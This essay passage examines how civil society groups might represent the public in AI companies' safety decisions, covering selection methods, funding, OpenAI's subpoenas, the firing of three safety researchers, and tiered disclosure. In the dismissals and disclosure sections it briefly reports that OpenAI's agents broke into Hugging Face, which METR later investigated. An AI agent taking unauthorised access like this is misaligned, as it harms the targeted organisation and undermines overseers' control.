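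*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared MAP-AI's letter with three others: one from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and two about independent evaluation. All four treated independent oversight as essential, and three called for shared standards. But the organisers had worked separately and few people had signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier saw as a critical lack of coordination. The small overlap is partly inevitable, since the employees' letter was for people who work at AI companies. Pielemeier also has a stake in the comparison. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead MAP-AI, and MAP-AI's letter recommends that companies adopt the initiative's principles.

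#### Does disagreement disqualify them?

Civil society groups disagree with one another, as do shareholders and members of parliament, who settle their disagreements by voting. AI companies also want different rules from one another, yet nobody concludes that they should have no part in writing standards. The public elected neither civil society groups nor the executives who now make these decisions.

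That last reply is only partly convincing, because one unelected group's power doesn't justify another's. A better answer is that a consumer organisation can represent consumers on a committee without claiming to represent everyone, just as a trade union represents workers. Its vote then needs to be one of several, and the committee needs a published reason for including each interest.

The letters broadly agree that outsiders should examine powerful models and that companies shouldn't judge their own safety alone. This suggests that representatives would have the clearest mandate on independent testing, and could push hard for it with most of civil society behind them. The letters differ on whether to stop development, so representatives would have to say whose view they were giving on that question.

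Quite different groups can agree on general aims. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. But endorsing the idea that humans should stay in charge is much easier than agreeing on how often a safeguard may fail.

### Appointed, nominated, elected or drawn by lot

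The method of choosing representatives affects both whom they resemble and whom they have to please.

| Method | What it does well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the company | Fills gaps in expertise quickly | The company passes over its critics |
| Nomination by organisations | Gives members a group that can question and replace them | People without an organisation have no voice |
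| Election | Lets people remove a representative they dislike | Few people vote, and organised campaigns win |
| Selection by lot | Produces a panel that resembles the population | Members need training and answer to nobody |

A company that appoints its own critics may choose well, as OpenAI's foundation did with Christiano, but it can choose someone more agreeable next time. Letting organisations nominate the critics removes that control but creates a new argument over which organisations may nominate. When the United Nations was planning its scientific panel on AI, a group of organisations welcomed rules on geographic and gender balance and on disclosing financial interests, but thought the overall text was too vague and left too much to discretion, according to Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*. A company that promised a "balanced" committee without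 defining balance would invite the same complaint.

Facebook's experience shows how badly elections can work among a company's users. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and almost nine in ten opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes. An election among users would also leave out people who are affected by an AI system but never use it, such as job applicants rejected by a model.

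Selection by lot avoids campaigns and makes it hard for a company to pack the panel. Ireland chose 99 citizens this way for an assembly that recommended liberalising abortion law, and voters backed the change by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. The members had expert briefings and several weekends to discuss the subject, so their recommendation was more considered than a poll answer. But a small panel can easily miss a minority. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of its members is

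*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

A randomly selected panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. With 100 members, the chance falls to 0.6%. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but someone then has to decide which groups.

No single method suits every decision. Organisations should probably nominate the people who examine test reports, because that work takes years of experience. A panel drawn by lot would be better placed to judge how much risk the public should accept from a model in return for its benefits. Disability groups and others with special knowledge could give evidence to that panel without voting.

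The number of votes each group gets can matter more than how it picks its members. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, recall the French Estates General of 1789, where the commoners represented at least 97% of the population but had one vote in three, so the clergy and the nobility could always outvote them. A company could produce much the same result by giving "the public" one seat and giving investors, business customers and software developers separate seats.

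### Who can afford to take part?

A representative has to read long technical documents, attend meetings and consult the people they represent. This is much harder for charities than for companies, as it is on European standards committees. If a charity with four full-time staff lends one of them to a committee for one day a week, it gives up 5% of its working time.

The gap is wider for groups outside Europe and North America. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, that it lacked expertise in AI policy and technology and could not afford to attend the main conferences. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that the people most exposed to AI's risks have the least capacity to govern them. A company that waits for qualified groups to volunteer will therefore hear mostly from people it already knows.

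Travel can be an obstacle even when someone else pays. When diplomats proposed holding the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York, civil society groups worried about the limits and risks that people from Global Majority countries faced there. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), they asked for safer and more accessible venues. The dialogue took place in Geneva in 2026, though the organisers may have chosen it for other reasons.

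Committees should train people who lack the necessary skills instead of excluding them. The AIDS activists who learned virology had no scientific credentials at first. Members also don't all need the same skills. A committee could employ its own statistician and security specialist to explain a test to a tenants' representative, and these experts would answer to the committee instead of the company. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wants the UN dialogue to find ways to finance Global South countries and support local research. Such research could help a representative from Kampala bring evidence about AI in Uganda, instead of commenting on a test designed around American users.

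Money need not be the obstacle. $10 million would support 50 representatives for a year at $200,000 each, including research help and travel. Anthropic raised about 8,000 times that amount in its public offering. The harder problem is taking the companies' money without letting them decide who receives it.

One solution is a compulsory levy. Each company would pay into a common fund according to its revenue, and a separate board would award grants lasting several years. A company could not cut off a critic's funding without breaking rules that apply to every company. Governments could pay instead, though ministers may also want to punish critics. Foundations can be more independent of companies and governments, but a group with a one-year grant has to worry about the next one. Combining the three sources is safer than relying on any one of them, provided no single funder supplies most of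 the money.

### When the company pays the campaigners

A campaign for children's safety in California shows why groups need to know who is funding them. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a chatbot bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The two organizations then proposed rival ballot measures, but on 9 January 2026 they announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) described as the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country.

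Other advocates disagreed. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write their own rules.

OpenAI also funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Several supporting organisations reportedly didn't know that OpenAI was funding the campaign. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, adds that the leader of one non-profit was left with "a very grimy feeling".

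OpenAI had publicly supported the joint measure since January, so its position wasn't secret. The complaint is that people recruiting for the coalition didn't disclose who was paying. That matters because a children's charity might support the policy but refuse to join a company's campaign for it.

Common Sense Media has continued to criticize AI companies publicly despite working with OpenAI. Its Youth AI Safety Institute published the critical test of ChatGPT for Teens in August, and in September it signed the American coalition's letter to senators, which said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". A group with other sources of income and a strong reputation can cooperate with a company on one subject and criticize it on another. A small charity that gets half its budget from one company would find this harder.

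Disclosure helps people judge a funded group's work. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a report that includes a roadmap for civil society, Faveri, Shank and colleagues state that Google's philanthropic arm paid for the report and that they have no conflicts of interest. Readers can then look for bias, though they can't tell which other subjects the authors might have studied with other funding.

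The OpenAI Foundation may make questions about independence more common. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the foundation's close ties to the company had unsettled other non-profits. Orson Aguilar, who helped lead a coalition of critics, asked whether it was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A charity hoping for a grant would have a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI, even if nobody at the foundation asked it to.

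### Subpoenas and dismissals

A company can pressure critics without funding them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk and suggested that he had connections to the groups. The groups considered the demands far too broad and saw them as intimidation.

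OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and also subpoenaed its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates both subpoenas to early August. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to the door at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about the bill.

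OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to silence anyone. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and links to competitors, according to The Decoder. He said using a sheriff's deputy was normal, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

A company may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying the groups that intervene against it in court. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed every private message about a transparency bill for a dispute over its own structure. The demands also burdened their recipients, whatever OpenAI's motives. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which also received a subpoena, said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation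 because of news about the dispute.

Staying outside OpenAI had not protected these groups. Company directors usually have insurance and a right to have their legal costs covered. A charity that takes part in a company's safety decisions should ask for the same, along with a promise that the company won't use unrelated lawsuits to demand the charity's communications with legislators.

#### Three researchers lose their jobs

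Outsiders often depend on staff for information, so the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 raises a related problem. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to the company's safety oversight groups about how they were dismissed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to his communications with the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing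 them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

The public record doesn't settle this. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers disclosed, and may have a good reason not to. A company must be able to dismiss someone who reveals a dangerous secret. But the three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen even if the company was right about them.

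An outside committee member would learn much less if employees were afraid to answer questions. The company could reduce that fear by deciding in advance what staff may tell outsiders, and by letting an independent person review any proposal to fire an employee for talking to them. The reviewer could read sensitive documents without publishing them.

Confidentiality agreements need similar limits. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from those promises. An outside representative should agree to protect specific secrets but should refuse any promise not to criticise the company.

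Dependence on access can have the same effect without any agreement. Someone who spends two years getting to know a company's engineers may hesitate to publish a harsh report if the company can stop inviting them. The public members of FINRA's board face a similar temptation to hold back. Fixed terms and a written right to information would make criticism less risky, because the company couldn't punish critics by cutting off their access.

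### What should stay secret?

Tiered access lets people see more or less safety information depending on their role and the checks they have passed. It is a middle course between making the information public and keeping it confidential, which companies sometimes speak of as the only options.

| Treatment | Information | Who sees it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Serious incidents, failed tests, corrective action, spending on safety, committee votes and dissents | Everyone |
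| Share under tiered access | Full test reports, near misses, objections from staff, anonymised conversations | Vetted committee members, evaluators and regulators |
| Withhold | Model weights, instructions for making weapons, unfixed security flaws, users' identities | Only people whose work requires it |

The moratorium's supporters asked companies to publish most of the items in the first row, though some would need redaction. METR published a detailed report on the July break-in at Hugging Face by the end of August, so an outside body can explain even a serious security incident fairly quickly.

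Tiered access works badly if the company alone decides which information belongs in each tier, since it could label an embarrassing result a security risk. The company should have to give a reason for each restriction, and an independent reviewer should be able to overrule it. Restrictions should also end once the danger has passed. For example, after engineers have fixed a security flaw, the case for hiding how long the fix took is weak.

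Civil society members could leak information, as could investors, auditors and employees. Any penalty should depend on what someone revealed. A member who publishes instructions for attacking a hospital should lose their seat and perhaps face prosecution, but one who tells a regulator that the company hid a failed test should have legal protection.

### The case for staying outside

Campaigners who refuse a seat make the serious argument that a group that helped approve a model will find it awkward to condemn that model if it harms someone, and the company can tell journalists that the group was part of the decision. Outsiders are free to use courts, legislatures, regulators and newspapers, which can force a company to act when a lone committee member cannot.

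OpenAI's restructuring supports this view. More than 50 organisations joined the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity in asking California's attorney general to intervene, according to the foundation's *Coalition Petition to CA Attorney General*. OpenAI later said that its non-profit would stay in control, and it made the concessions the attorneys general wanted. The petitioners weren't solely responsible, since Meta had objected too, but they got help from an official with power over OpenAI, which probably achieved more than one vote on its board would have.

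But outside pressure is often slow. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in late 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 the *Times* and 16 other media organisations were still accusing the company of withholding evidence and asking the court to punish it. Even a successful demand for evidence may not inform the public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes a protective order that bars people who receive material in the case from disclosing it without permission. Outside lawyers may therefore be as bound to secrecy as a company director.

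Legislatures can't always get an answer either. A British parliamentary committee published a report on AI and human rights, and the government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. It still hadn't come by 1 December, and campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Courts and legislatures also tend to act after an AI system is released, while a civil society representative on a committee may see a problem before then.

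Groups can keep much of their freedom if they negotiate the terms of a seat before accepting it. The company's rules, or a contract, should let a representative:

- publish a dissent at the same time as the decision, leaving out only dangerous details;
- say publicly when missing information prevented them from reaching a conclusion;
- resign at any time and explain why;
- have colleagues who campaign, lobby or sue without consulting them.

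A company director's duties could conflict with some of these rights, so a group that wants to keep suing would do better with a place on a panel that has a contractual veto than with a seat on the board. It could also leave the board seat to another organisation. One group might negotiate over test reports while another lobbies for a law, and the threat of that law may make the company more willing to listen to the first group.

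A representative who publishes a dissent but stays would still bear some responsibility. If they lose every important vote for two years, their presence may be helping the company look accountable. At the start, while they are still independent enough to decide, they should agree with their own organisation on what would make them leave, such as a second release over their written objection.
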